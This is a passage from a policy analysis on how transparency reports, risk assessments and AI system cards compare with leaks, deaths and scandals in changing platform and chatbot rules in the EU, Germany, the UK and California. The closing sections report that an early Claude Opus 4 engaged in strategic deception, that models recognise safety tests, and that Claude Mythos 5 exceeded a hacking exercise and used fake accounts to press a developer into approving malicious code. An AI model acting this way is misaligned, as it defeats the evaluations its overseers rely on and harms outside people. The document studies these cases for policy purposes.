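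The bands meet the fourth grade, "text demonstrably altered", because Congress would have had no reason to write them if companies had not been publishing transparency reports and fighting to include more in them. As with California's clause on system cards, legislators wrote an existing company practice into law.

The same Act also ended the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records, but the credit for that belongs to the Snowden leaks. No company report had revealed the programme, and Verizon published its first transparency report only in January 2014. The leaks also explain much of the pressure for the bands, since Google had accepted the vaguer arrangement for national security letters only three months before the leaks.

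Google also used its request figures in a campaign to change a 1986 law that let investigators read some emails more than 180 days old without a warrant. In 2016, the House of Representatives voted 419 to 0 for a bill to require warrants, but the Senate never voted on it.

### Facebook's suspiciously small number

From January 2018, Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) required large social networks to remove "manifestly unlawful" posts within 24 hours of a complaint, and most other unlawful posts within a week. Networks that received more than 100 complaints a year also had to publish a report every six months on the complaints and how they handled them.

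In the first reports, from July 2018, Twitter counted about 265,000 complaints and YouTube about 215,000, but Facebook counted complaints about only 1,704 pieces of content. Removal rates ranged from about 11% at Twitter to 27% at YouTube.

The hundredfold difference in complaints reflected how Facebook collected and counted them, rather than how happy German users were with the company. Facebook had put its NetzDG complaint form on a separate page that was hard to find, while the ordinary report button was right beside each post. Most people used the button. Facebook handled those complaints under its own community standards and left them out of the report. In July 2019 Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million, saying the incomplete figures gave the public a distorted picture of how much illegal content users had reported and how the company had dealt with it.

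In its September 2020 evaluation of NetzDG, the justice ministry concluded that the law had largely achieved its aims and that networks were handling complaints better. It still wanted complaint forms that were easier to use and reports that were easier to compare. The ministry found no solid evidence of widespread "overblocking", the removal of lawful posts to avoid fines, which had been critics' main fear. The companies' reports could hardly have settled that question, because they gave totals and not the posts themselves.

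An amendment took effect in June 2021. It required networks to add several things to their reports:

- how they used automated tools to find illegal content
- how many users appealed against decisions, and with what result
- whether they had given researchers access to data
- how the figures compared with those in earlier reports

The amendment also changed the rules on conduct. It required networks to offer an appeals procedure and a complaint form that was easy to use and easy to spot while viewing the post. The form requirement is the best example in this history of a platform's report contributing to a rule on conduct, because Facebook's figure was so far out of line with YouTube's that it drew attention to Facebook's hidden form. I would not put the case above the third grade, "cited as a reason", because anyone who tried to complain on Facebook could discover the same problem.

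Another change to NetzDG that year required platforms to pass serious cases to the federal police. It followed a politician's murder and an attack on a synagogue in 2019. Most of NetzDG lapsed in May 2024, when Germany adapted its law to the Digital Services Act.

### Why the EU imposed templates

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022, requires almost all online services except small ones to report on how they moderate content. The strictest duties fall on "very large" platforms and search engines, which must report every six months.

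The first reports repeated the German problem on a larger scale. According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, they "varied widely in format and content moderation categories" and covered different periods. The Commission responded with mandatory templates in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024). Services now fill in the same machine-readable tables, publish them within two months of the end of the reporting period, and keep them public for at least five years. Very large services began collecting data this way in July 2025 and published the results in February 2026.

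This case also reaches the third grade, though the Commission acted because the reports were inconsistent, not because of anything they revealed about harmful content. The DSA had already given the Commission the power to impose templates, so legislators had evidently expected this problem.

The templates have made the reports easier to check. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) points out that anyone can now compare how many decisions platforms make about, for example, scams or the protection of minors. The categories also match those in a public database where platforms must record their reasons for each moderation decision.

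*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the two sources for eight social media platforms, using 630 million database entries from the second half of 2025. The two should give similar counts of the actions a platform took on its own initiative against breaches of its terms. The counts for Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest were fairly close. But YouTube reported about 30 million such actions, excluding advertisements, and recorded only 170,000 in the database. LinkedIn reported 4 million and recorded 150,000, while X reported nearly 21 million and recorded none.

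A regulator could not safely base a rule about moderation on figures like these, and Trujillo and colleagues propose further improvements to reporting as remedies. According to the recitals of the template regulation, companies must keep old reports partly to help the Commission evaluate the DSA itself, so the reports may still contribute to a revision of the law.

### The annual report on systemic risks

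The DSA also makes very large services assess their "systemic risks" every year, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children, and take measures against them. The services send these assessments to the Commission and a national regulator, and later publish them. Article 35(2) requires the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, to work with the Commission on a yearly report on the most prominent and recurrent risks and the best practices for reducing them.

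This process does get the assessments to officials, and the officials read them. Scott (2025), in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*, writes that regulators had "scoured these documents" over the previous year. The Board published its first report in November 2025 and its second in July 2026.

For the second, the European Board for Digital Services (2026) used the published assessments of 25 services, audits, advertising archives, academic research and submissions from civil society groups. It included reports from online marketplaces that banned sellers return under new identities after making superficial changes to their products, and that generative AI lets people produce convincing fake reviews in bulk. Some search engines reported that they had restricted image search so that it cannot match the faces of private individuals. The Board also included risks that companies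 had not reported, if several independent experts had confirmed them.

The Board expressly declined to turn these observations into advice, although several could be used that way. It wrote that nothing in the report should be read as guidance on complying with the risk rules. Article 35(2) calls for best practices, but the Board described companies' measures without calling any of them "best" or even "good". It hopes to identify some best practices in later editions, as experience accumulates.

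Watolla (2026), in *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, criticised the first report on similar grounds, for listing measures without assessing whether they worked and for not making clear which sources supported which claims. Watolla also shows that comparison would have been hard because the platforms rated the severity of risks differently. Snapchat used three levels, Pinterest four, Meta five and Google none. Watolla's complaint that the Board covered only risks that had already materialised seems mistaken, because the sentence quoted in support says that the report is not an overview of such risks.

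The Commission can issue guidelines on specific risks under Article 35(3), and it did so for elections in March 2024, before the companies had published any of their assessments. Its guidelines on protecting minors, which it uses as a benchmark for enforcement, rest on a different article of the DSA and came out in July 2025, four months before the Board's first report. Officials had been reading the assessments for some time by then and may have learned from them, but on the available evidence the link between the assessments and the guidelines is rated "no trace".

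The assessments have had a clearer effect on enforcement. In May 2026 the Commission found that Temu, an online marketplace, had not properly assessed the risk of illegal products on its site. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) puts the fine at €200 million. As with Facebook in Germany, regulators penalised the company for a poor account of its own platform, and the rule stayed the same.

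### A number with legal consequences

One disclosure under the DSA has direct legal consequences. Every six months, online platforms and search engines must publish their average monthly number of users in the EU. If the number reaches 45 million, about a tenth of the EU's population, the Commission can designate the service as "very large", which brings it under the stricter duties. A lower number can also lead the Commission to end a designation, as it did in May 2025 for Stripchat, a pornographic site, whose extra duties lapsed four months later.

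The Commission must adopt a decision to designate a platform, and it may use sources other than the company's declared user count. PPC Land notes that the Commission publishes companies' figures without endorsing their methods. A company close to the threshold therefore has good reason to care how it counts users. The Commission designated Roblox, a gaming platform, in August 2026, after the company had declared 46.6 million users.

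The online retailer Zalando reported more than 83 million users but argued in court that only about 31 million counted, because the rest had seen only Zalando's own goods, not those of outside sellers. The EU's General Court rejected this argument in September 2025 because Zalando could not show which users had seen only its own goods.

The rules for counting users are still imprecise. Trujillo and colleagues found that YouTube had declared 47 million users in the Netherlands, a country of 18 million people. Google complained in its report that the Commission had given no precise guidance on how to count users. YouTube is so far above the EU-wide threshold that the error hardly matters for its designation, but imprecise counting could determine whether a service the size of Roblox is designated.

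### ChatGPT crosses the threshold

OpenAI publishes a user number for ChatGPT search, the part of the chatbot that looks things up on the web. It rose quickly:

| Six months ending | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search | Compared with 45 million |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million | A quarter |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million | Just below |
| September 2025 | About 120 million | 2.7 times |
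| March 2026 | 159.1 million | 3.5 times |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million | 4.1 times |

The first two figures come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*. The latest comes from OpenAI's help page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, where the company says nobody should use the number for any other purpose.

OpenAI published the figure of 120 million in October 2025. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was above the threshold and that officials were assessing it (GDN Online). In February 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told members of the European Parliament that she aimed to finish the assessment in the first quarter of the year (Agence Europe, *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’*, 2026). The Commission missed that target and was still deciding in late April, when OpenAI announced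 the figure of 159 million (Brandstätter, *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law*, 2026).

The number was never in serious doubt, but ChatGPT was hard to classify because legislators wrote the DSA before it existed, with social networks, marketplaces and conventional search engines in mind. The Commission settled the question on 31 August 2026 by designating ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. According to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026), the Commission reasoned that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that answers users' prompts partly by searching the web.

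The stricter duties apply by January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI will have to assess and reduce systemic risks, undergo independent audits, publish an archive of its advertisements and give approved researchers access to data.

It is less clear how much of ChatGPT these duties cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the declared users are only some of ChatGPT's users and many conversations involve no web search. They argue that the chat function may still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If the Commission disagrees, the assessment might not cover a teenager who confides in ChatGPT without triggering a search.

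ChatGPT's designation did not change a rule in the sense used here, because the text of the DSA stayed the same. But a published figure brought a company under duties that affect its conduct, which no system card has done. This was possible because legislators had decided in advance which figure to use and what duties it would trigger. Even so, the process took ten months, although the service had declared more than twice the threshold.

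### Rules on reporting or rules on conduct?

Platform reports have changed the rules on reporting much more often than the rules on conduct.

| Disclosure | Change to rules on reporting | Change to rules on conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Government-request reports | Bands for national security orders | End of bulk phone records collection, because of the leaks |
| NetzDG reports | More detailed reports from 2021 | More visible complaint forms, partly because of Facebook's report |
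| DSA transparency reports | Mandatory templates | None traced |
| DSA risk assessments | None traced | Guidelines on minors, with no traced link |
| DSA user numbers | None traced | No new text, but existing duties extend to more services |

One reason is that officials can see a report's flaws by reading it. An official who cannot compare two reports needs no further proof that the format should change. But to show that a platform removes too many lawful posts, the official would need to see the posts.

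Reporting rules are also easier to change. The Commission could adopt its templates without a new vote in the European Parliament, but a new duty to remove or restrict content would probably need legislation and would meet far more opposition from companies. Politics may therefore explain the pattern as much as the quality of the reports does.

If AI follows the same course, system cards will lead first to standard formats and filing duties, and only rarely to limits on what developers may build or release. California's law fits this pattern so far, since it regulates disclosure and not which models developers may release. A single rule restricting a type of model because of a system card result would be evidence against the pattern. Such a rule may be more likely where all developers must report the same result. In the German case over complaint forms, Facebook's figure attracted attention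 only because its competitors had to answer the same question.

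## Do accidents, lawsuits and leaks change rules more than disclosures do?

Platform reports have rarely led to new limits on what companies may do. Leaks, deaths and scandals have done so more often. Some recent cases are documented well enough to show how long the new rule took and whether officials cited the event as their reason.

### Two leaks about Meta

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, leaked internal files to The Wall Street Journal. Some of them showed that Instagram was harming teenage girls' mental health. On 5 October she testified at a Senate hearing titled "Protecting Kids Online: Testimony from a Facebook Whistleblower" (Good Morning America, 2021). Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn introduced the Kids Online Safety Act four months later.

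Her influence on the bill is well documented. Her leak first drew Blumenthal to the issue, according to CT Mirror (2025). In WUSF's *Bipartisan safety legislation is designed to protect children online* (2022), the presenter introduced the two senators by saying that her documents had "prompted Congress to act". The sponsors' announcement, the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn & Blumenthal Introduce Comprehensive Kids’ Online Safety Legislation* (2022), credits press reporting and five hearings. The Hill's *A year after bombshell Facebook disclosure, fight for kids’ online safety* describes further efforts in state legislatures and federal agencies.

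Haugen's leak clearly changed what senators worked on, but the bill had still not become federal law by September 2025, almost four years after she testified. The Senate had passed a version in 2024 by 91 votes to 3.

The second leak showed that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Horwitz (2025) reported it on 14 August 2025 in *Meta let chatbots engage in inappropriate conversations with minors, Reuters reports*. Senator Josh Hawley published a letter opening an inquiry the next day (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025). A letter to Meta from Senator Brian Schatz, dated 19 August, cites the Reuters story in a footnote (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2025). Meta replied that the leaked document also contained notes by teams "grappling with different hypothetical scenarios", according to the BBC's *Meta investigated over AI having 'sensual'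 chats with children*.

The leaked document ran to more than 200 pages and set out which answers staff and contractors should treat as acceptable. The software developer Simon Willison called such documents "some of the best documentation out there" on what behavior to expect from these systems (Willison (2025), in *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids*). A system card mostly reports how a model performed in tests, whereas this document recorded what the company had decided to permit. Meta would very likely not have published those passages voluntarily, and it withdrew some of them after Reuters asked.

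### Two deaths and two California laws

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversation with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that offers invented characters as companions. His family sued that October. California state senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243, a bill on companion chatbots, on 30 January 2025, and it became law on 13 October (Plural Policy's *SB 243* (2025)), about 19 months after the death and 12 months after the lawsuit.

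Padilla cited Setzer's death as a reason for SB 243. In a statement included in the staff analysis for a July hearing, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243* (2025), he wrote that when "a teenager in Florida" ended his life, it "became evident just how dangerous this technology can be for children". The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), contains no findings and no mention of a specific case. Newsom referred only to "truly horrific and tragic examples" in the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California’s leadership in protecting children* (2025). Setzer's death falls in the third grade, "cited as a reason", on the scale used for disclosures.

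The lawsuit may have mattered as much as the death. Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado, used the same service and died three months before Setzer, but reports of her family's lawsuit appeared only in September 2025. Neither of that year's Assembly analyses mentions her. Setzer's family also included his conversations with the chatbot in court papers, and committee staff reprinted them at length. Lawsuits can also make company secrets public. In November 2023 six senators demanded documents from Mark Zuckerberg after a court unsealed a complaint by the Massachusetts attorney general, who alleged that Meta's executives knew their products harmed children (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Bipartisan senators demand documents from Mark Zuckerberg after newly unsealed court filing* (2023)).

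SB 243 regulates conduct as well as reporting. Operators must have a protocol to stop their chatbots from producing content about suicide and to refer users in distress to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue.

A second death came to light while the bill was in the Assembly. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, had killed himself in April 2025 after discussing his suicidal thoughts with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI in August. Staff added the case to their September analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025). But the same analysis describes amendments that weakened the bill. Legislators replaced outside audits with self-reporting, exempted smart speakers and many video game bots, and limited the three-hour reminders to known minors. The Tech Oversight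 Project, an advocacy group, withdrew its support and warned of "a false sense of protection". Legislators narrowed SB 243 despite the two deaths, much as they narrowed SB 53 that month.

One change between the July and September versions strengthened SB 243 by requiring reasonable measures to stop chatbots from showing minors sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct. Reuters had published Meta's rules between the two versions. The change looks like an effect of the leak, but the September analysis doesn't mention Meta's rules, and Setzer's family had already alleged that the chatbot had sexual conversations with him.

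Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering minors chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm. He promised to work on another bill in 2026, which led to SB 1119. He signed it on 10 September 2026, 17 months after Raine's death and about a year after the lawsuit. According to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026), the law is named after Raine. It limits how long minors can talk to a chatbot and requires operators to alert parents to threats of self-harm. Raine's mother, who had gone to Sacramento to argue for it, said that ChatGPT knew her son had a plan and "no alarm bells went off" (Wolffe, The Sacramento Bee).

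Legislators in other states were working on similar bills. Hawaii's had passed committees in both chambers by February 2026, and Aloha State Daily's *'AI psychosis' bills pass Senate, House committees* (2026) mentions Raine's death as background. A House committee approved Oregon's bill 8–0 the same month (Nieubuurt, *SB 1546 B Staff Measure Summary*, 2026).

### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

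On 27 October 2025, two months after the Raines sued and two weeks after Newsom signed SB 243, OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users showed signs of a mental health crisis. About 0.15% of users in a given week showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, according to KTNV's *OpenAI says ChatGPT can now better respond to conversations about self-harm*.

OpenAI disclosed these figures itself, but it did so under pressure and presented them alongside good news. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) announced that the company's work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%.

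The figures in OpenAI's post resembled ones that California had just decided not to require. The July version of SB 243 would have made operators report how often they detected suicidal thoughts among users, and how often the chatbot raised the subject. Trade groups objected to the cost. Staff replied that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already had systems for detecting such conversations, so they presumably counted those conversations too. The final law requires operators to report only how often they referred users to crisis services and what protocols they have. OpenAI's post suggests that staff were right that a company could count these conversations.

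The figures reached legislators through a newspaper. In *AB 1988* (April 2026), staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that "OpenAI's own data" suggested about 560,000 weekly users might show signs of psychosis or mania. Their footnote cites a December Wall Street Journal article rather than OpenAI. They repeated the figure and footnote in *SB 1119* (July 2026). Both times, they used the psychosis figure rather than the one on suicidal intent, although suicide and self-harm were central to the bills.

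The number is an estimate of how many users show signs of illness, some of whom would be ill even if they had never used a chatbot. But staff placed it between mentions of a psychiatrist's patients and a series of wrongful death lawsuits, where a reader could easily take it for a count of people harmed by ChatGPT. In July they added that "preliminary statistics are trending in a troubling direction", but OpenAI had published only one estimate, which is not enough to show a trend. The figure belongs in the second grade, "cited as background", because the case for either bill would stand without it.

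OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* contains potentially more useful evidence. On a test of mental health conversations, the August version of GPT-5 scored 0.273 and the October version 0.926, where higher is better. For emotional reliance, the scores were 0.507 and 0.976. OpenAI cautions that the error rates do not represent average use, but the scores show that a product on sale in August did badly on hard cases and that OpenAI could greatly improve it within two months. This evidence would have been a strong argument for a minimum standard, but OpenAI published it only after it had a better version to announce.

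### Grok and the bans on "nudification"

In early 2026, users of Elon Musk's platform X used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. Grok reportedly made millions of these images, some showing minors (The Brussels Times, *EU agrees to water-down AI rules but bans deepfake nude apps*). France, Germany and the UK opened investigations, and Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok.

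The EU was already amending the AI Act through a package that the European Commission had proposed in late 2025 to simplify the Act and delay some of its duties. Member states added a ban on AI systems that make such images at the last minute, on 10 March, and the European Parliament followed a day later. Member states probably added the ban because France and Spain had pressed for it throughout, and Germany and Slovakia joined them in threatening to block the whole package without it. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* instead attributes the political impetus to a Commission letter acknowledging that existing law did not ban these systems, but it dates the Commission's confirmation to 11 March, too late to explain the member states' decision.

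Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57 (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The Council, which represents the member states, adopted it on 29 June, about six months after the scandal (Digital Policy Alert, *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, 2026). The ban is due to take effect on 2 December 2026. It covers systems built to make such images and systems sold without reasonable safeguards against making them (Law Society of Ireland, *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps*, 2026), so it can apply to a general chatbot like Grok.

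EU institutions announced a ban on "nudification" apps in general, and the link to Grok comes mainly from the press. Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules* calls it a new ban "in the wake of the Grok scandal". The drafts support that link, because member states added the ban to a package the Commission had proposed before the scandal. This is the only event here I would put in the fourth grade, "text demonstrably altered".

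The UK moved faster because it already had much of the law it needed. A 2025 act had made it a crime to create such images or ask for them, but the government had not brought the offence into force. It did so in response to Grok, according to *UK pushes up a law criminalizing deepfake nudes in response to Grok* (Peters, 2026). The government was also planning to ban nudification tools through a crime bill already before Parliament (The Christian Institute, *UK Govt to criminalise ‘disgusting’ AI-generated nudes*).

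That bill became law on 29 April. It gives platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images after a valid report. It also provides for bringing AI chatbots under the rules on illegal content, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026) gives Grok as the example of a chatbot covered by the Act.

| Event | Rule | Time from event to rule | Where officials name the event |
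|---|---|---|---|
| Haugen's leak, 2021 | No federal law by September 2025 | A bill four months after her testimony | Senate hearing |
| Leak of Meta's chatbot rules, August 2025 | None traced | An inquiry the next day | Senators' letters |
| Death of Sewell Setzer, February 2024 | SB 243 | 19 months, or 12 from the lawsuit | Padilla's statement, without the name |
| Death of Adam Raine, April 2025 | SB 1119 | 17 months, or about 12 from the lawsuit | Committee analysis |
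| Grok images, early 2026 | EU ban | About six months | None traced; press reports name Grok |
| Grok images, early 2026 | UK Crime and Policing Act | About four months | None traced; press reports name Grok |

### Why harm moves legislators

Legislators can understand what happened to Adam Raine without a technical adviser. To act on OpenAI's warning that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices make biological threats, they have to trust a company's test and its forecast. With a death or a humiliating photograph, the harm has already happened, often to someone whose family will testify. It also suggests a particular remedy. If a chatbot kept talking to a suicidal boy and nobody was told, a duty to alert parents is an obvious response, whereas a score on a biology test does not suggest any one rule.

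It is also hard for companies to oppose such a rule. OpenAI supported SB 1119 while Raine's family was suing the company. Much of the bill's framework came from a ballot measure on chatbots that OpenAI had earlier attempted with the advocacy group Common Sense Media. Leaks also make people suspect bad faith. Hawley complained that Meta retracted parts of its rules "only after Meta got CAUGHT", which he could not have said if Meta had published them.

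The rules that followed these events are also stronger. California limited children's time with chatbots, the EU banned a type of system, and the UK created criminal offences. The disclosures examined so far mostly led to disclosure requirements.

Vividness explains only part of the speed. The EU and the UK acted within months because they could add to a bill already in progress or start enforcing an existing offence. The senators responding to Haugen had to start a new bill and were still trying to pass it years later. A disclosure can also lead to a rule quickly if the rule is easy to issue, as when Trump signed his executive order eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos.

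### What a company can tell legislators that an accident cannot

Anthropic's warning had the advantage of coming before a disaster. System cards mostly deal with dangers such as biological weapons and attacks on power grids, where the first disaster might kill a great many people, so a legislature that waits for one before changing the rules would act too late to prevent those deaths.

Companies can also warn about smaller harms. In spring 2025 OpenAI withdrew part of a ChatGPT update after four days because it had made the chatbot too flattering, and publicly explained why. California staff cited the episode that July, when trade groups wanted general-purpose chatbots left out of SB 243. Staff argued that flattery could make suicidal thoughts worse and that people formed attachments to ChatGPT too. They also relied on research and press reports, so the bill would probably have covered ChatGPT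 without OpenAI's statement. But OpenAI had disclosed the problem before the Raines filed the August lawsuit that made it famous.

Disclosures are also better at showing what is technically possible. A court complaint can show that nobody intervened in one conversation, but not how a company's detection system works across millions of them. AB 1988 would require a chatbot to pause after a user's second apparent crisis within 72 hours, until a person has reviewed the conversation. Staff analyzing the bill quoted OpenAI's published policy, which describes automated systems that flag content and people who may review it.

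OpenAI admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* that its software sometimes failed to block content because it underestimated how serious the content was. The company also said it was working to keep its safeguards reliable in long conversations. A regulator could use this to require, for example, that developers test chatbots over hundreds of messages instead of one.

### Limits of the comparison

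These cases were selected because officials reacted to them, so they are not a fair sample. Newspapers reported in March 2023 that a Belgian man had killed himself after a chatbot encouraged him, but California's bill came almost two years later, after a death in the United States. Many other incidents presumably changed no rules.

A bill sponsor's account of an event deserves the same caution as a citation of a system card, because a legislator who already wants a bill has every reason to mention a grieving family. Many of the facts are also untested. The Setzer family settled in January 2026, and most of the other cases that California staff listed were allegations in lawsuits.

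Events and disclosures are hard to separate, too. Haugen leaked documents that Facebook's own staff had written, and OpenAI published its figures after a death and a lawsuit. The laws also cover different subjects. Politicians of all parties want to protect children from suicide and sexual abuse, but they disagree about whether to regulate frontier models at all, so a law on chatbots might move faster than SB 53 or the RAISE Act, whatever prompted it.

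The Raine case and OpenAI's figures come closest to a like-for-like comparison, since they involve the same product, kind of harm and legislature within a few months of each other. Raine's name is on the law, while the committee's analysis mentions OpenAI's data in part of one sentence.

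## How far can rule-makers rely on what developers disclose?

When committee staff in Sacramento repeated OpenAI's estimate of users with signs of psychosis, they had no way to check it. OpenAI had chosen what to count, how to count it and when to publish. Rule-makers who base a rule on a system card take a similar risk. The card may omit the subject of the rule or give an unrepresentative picture, or they may misread it.

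### What developers leave out

The best-known measure of completeness is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have compiled since 2023. They score each developer on 100 indicators, each covering one kind of information it could disclose, such as the sources of its training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives 13 companies an average of 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and what happens once people use their models.

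The drop in the average score is probably misleading, because Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new indicators, made several old ones harder to satisfy, and scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time. The gap between companies is more informative, because all 13 faced the same questions. Stanford University (2025) attributes that gap mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency, rather than to incentives across the industry. Legislators therefore know most about the companies that choose to disclose more.

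The *AI Transparency Atlas* concentrates on safety, giving 45% of its points to safety tests and severe risks. Its automated system searches the web for a model's documentation, and three language models then vote on whether each item is detailed, merely mentioned or absent. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3. Deceptive behaviour, hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) and child safety were each worth four points per model, or 200 points across all 50. The models lost 148, 124 and 116 of those points respectively.

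The two studies disagree sharply about xAI, which the *AI Transparency Atlas* places among the leaders at about 80%. One likely reason is that xAI's card for Grok 4.1 concentrates on refusals, misuse and resistance to attack, which earn many marks in the *Atlas*, whereas the Stanford index also covers subjects such as data and computing power. A legislator who quoted either score as a measure of xAI's openness would mislead people. Both studies also measure whether a company has addressed a subject, so a false statement could earn as many marks as a true one.

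### Late and missing cards

Developers sometimes release a model before publishing its card, or without one. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model in late March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published a card in August.

At an international summit in Seoul in 2024, Google and other developers promised to be open about how they assess severe risks. Time reported in August 2025 that 60 British parliamentarians had signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking that promise through its delay. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. The dispute was hard to settle because the promise was voluntary and did not clearly define when a model counted as released.

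California's law is clearer on both points. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) explains that a developer must publish its model transparency report before or when it deploys a frontier model. To "deploy" means to make the model available to a third party for use, which would probably cover an "experimental" release to the public. OpenAI's excuse for GPT-4.1 would now depend on the computing power used in training rather than on what the company chose to call a frontier model.

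### Choosing what to report

Developers run many more tests than they publish. OpenAI, for example, published the August version of GPT-5's poor scores on mental health conversations only when it had a better version to announce. Outsiders can seldom tell what a company has held back, but in 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, read both the public and private versions of a report by Anthropic.

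In the public version, from August, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

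The public statement was accurate, and Anthropic believed its estimate was more likely too high than too low. But a reader would be unlikely to guess from "not yet" that the figure might be 1.97. The difference matters because a company's safety rules may depend on such estimates. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by July.

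METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The public therefore cannot see much of the basis for METR's view, and has to trust METR in place of Anthropic. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers, which is a reasonable concern for anyone who worries about a race between companies.

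California's law would probably not have prevented any of this. It lets developers redact documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, if they describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that the September 2025 amendments exempted statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The statement "not yet by a factor of 2" would very likely qualify for that exemption.

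### Results that are hard to compare

Even complete and honest cards may be difficult to compare. The *AI Transparency Atlas* found 947 different section names in the cards it examined, including 97 for information about how to use a model. A patient reader can work out which sections correspond, but can't correct for differences in the tests themselves.

A system card may report test results for a different version of the model than the one released. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, to test an early version for sabotage and deception. Apollo found that it engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied, and advised against deploying it even inside the company. Anthropic published this advice in the system card. It attributed the behaviour largely to the early version's readiness to follow harmful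 instructions, which later training mostly corrected, and it believed the finished model behaved about as well as others in use. But it had not run Apollo's tests on the finished model, so its evidence for this was indirect.

Cards also contain mistakes. Anthropic corrected some wrong figures for a coding test in the Claude Opus 4 card on 2 September 2025, more than three months after publication. The correction came nine days before the California committee's hearing on SB 53.

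### Models that recognise a test

A model may also notice that it is being tested. If it behaves well only in tests, a good score is weak evidence of how it will behave in actual use. According to its system card, Claude Opus 4 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was probably undergoing safety testing.

By 2026 outside reviewers treated models' awareness of being tested as a serious weakness in developers' safety claims. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was that this awareness might weaken the evidence that the model was well behaved. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published in December, also discusses the problem. OpenAI supplements its fixed tests by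 monitoring models during training and in use. This should help because a model doing ordinary work has less reason to suspect a test.

The UK's AISI ran into the problem after a hacking exercise went wrong. It had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

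Anthropic and AISI both investigated afterwards and found that newer models behaved better. They disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the newer models recognising the test. An official with only a system card could not resolve a disagreement between the developer and a specialist government institute.

### METR's review of the risk report

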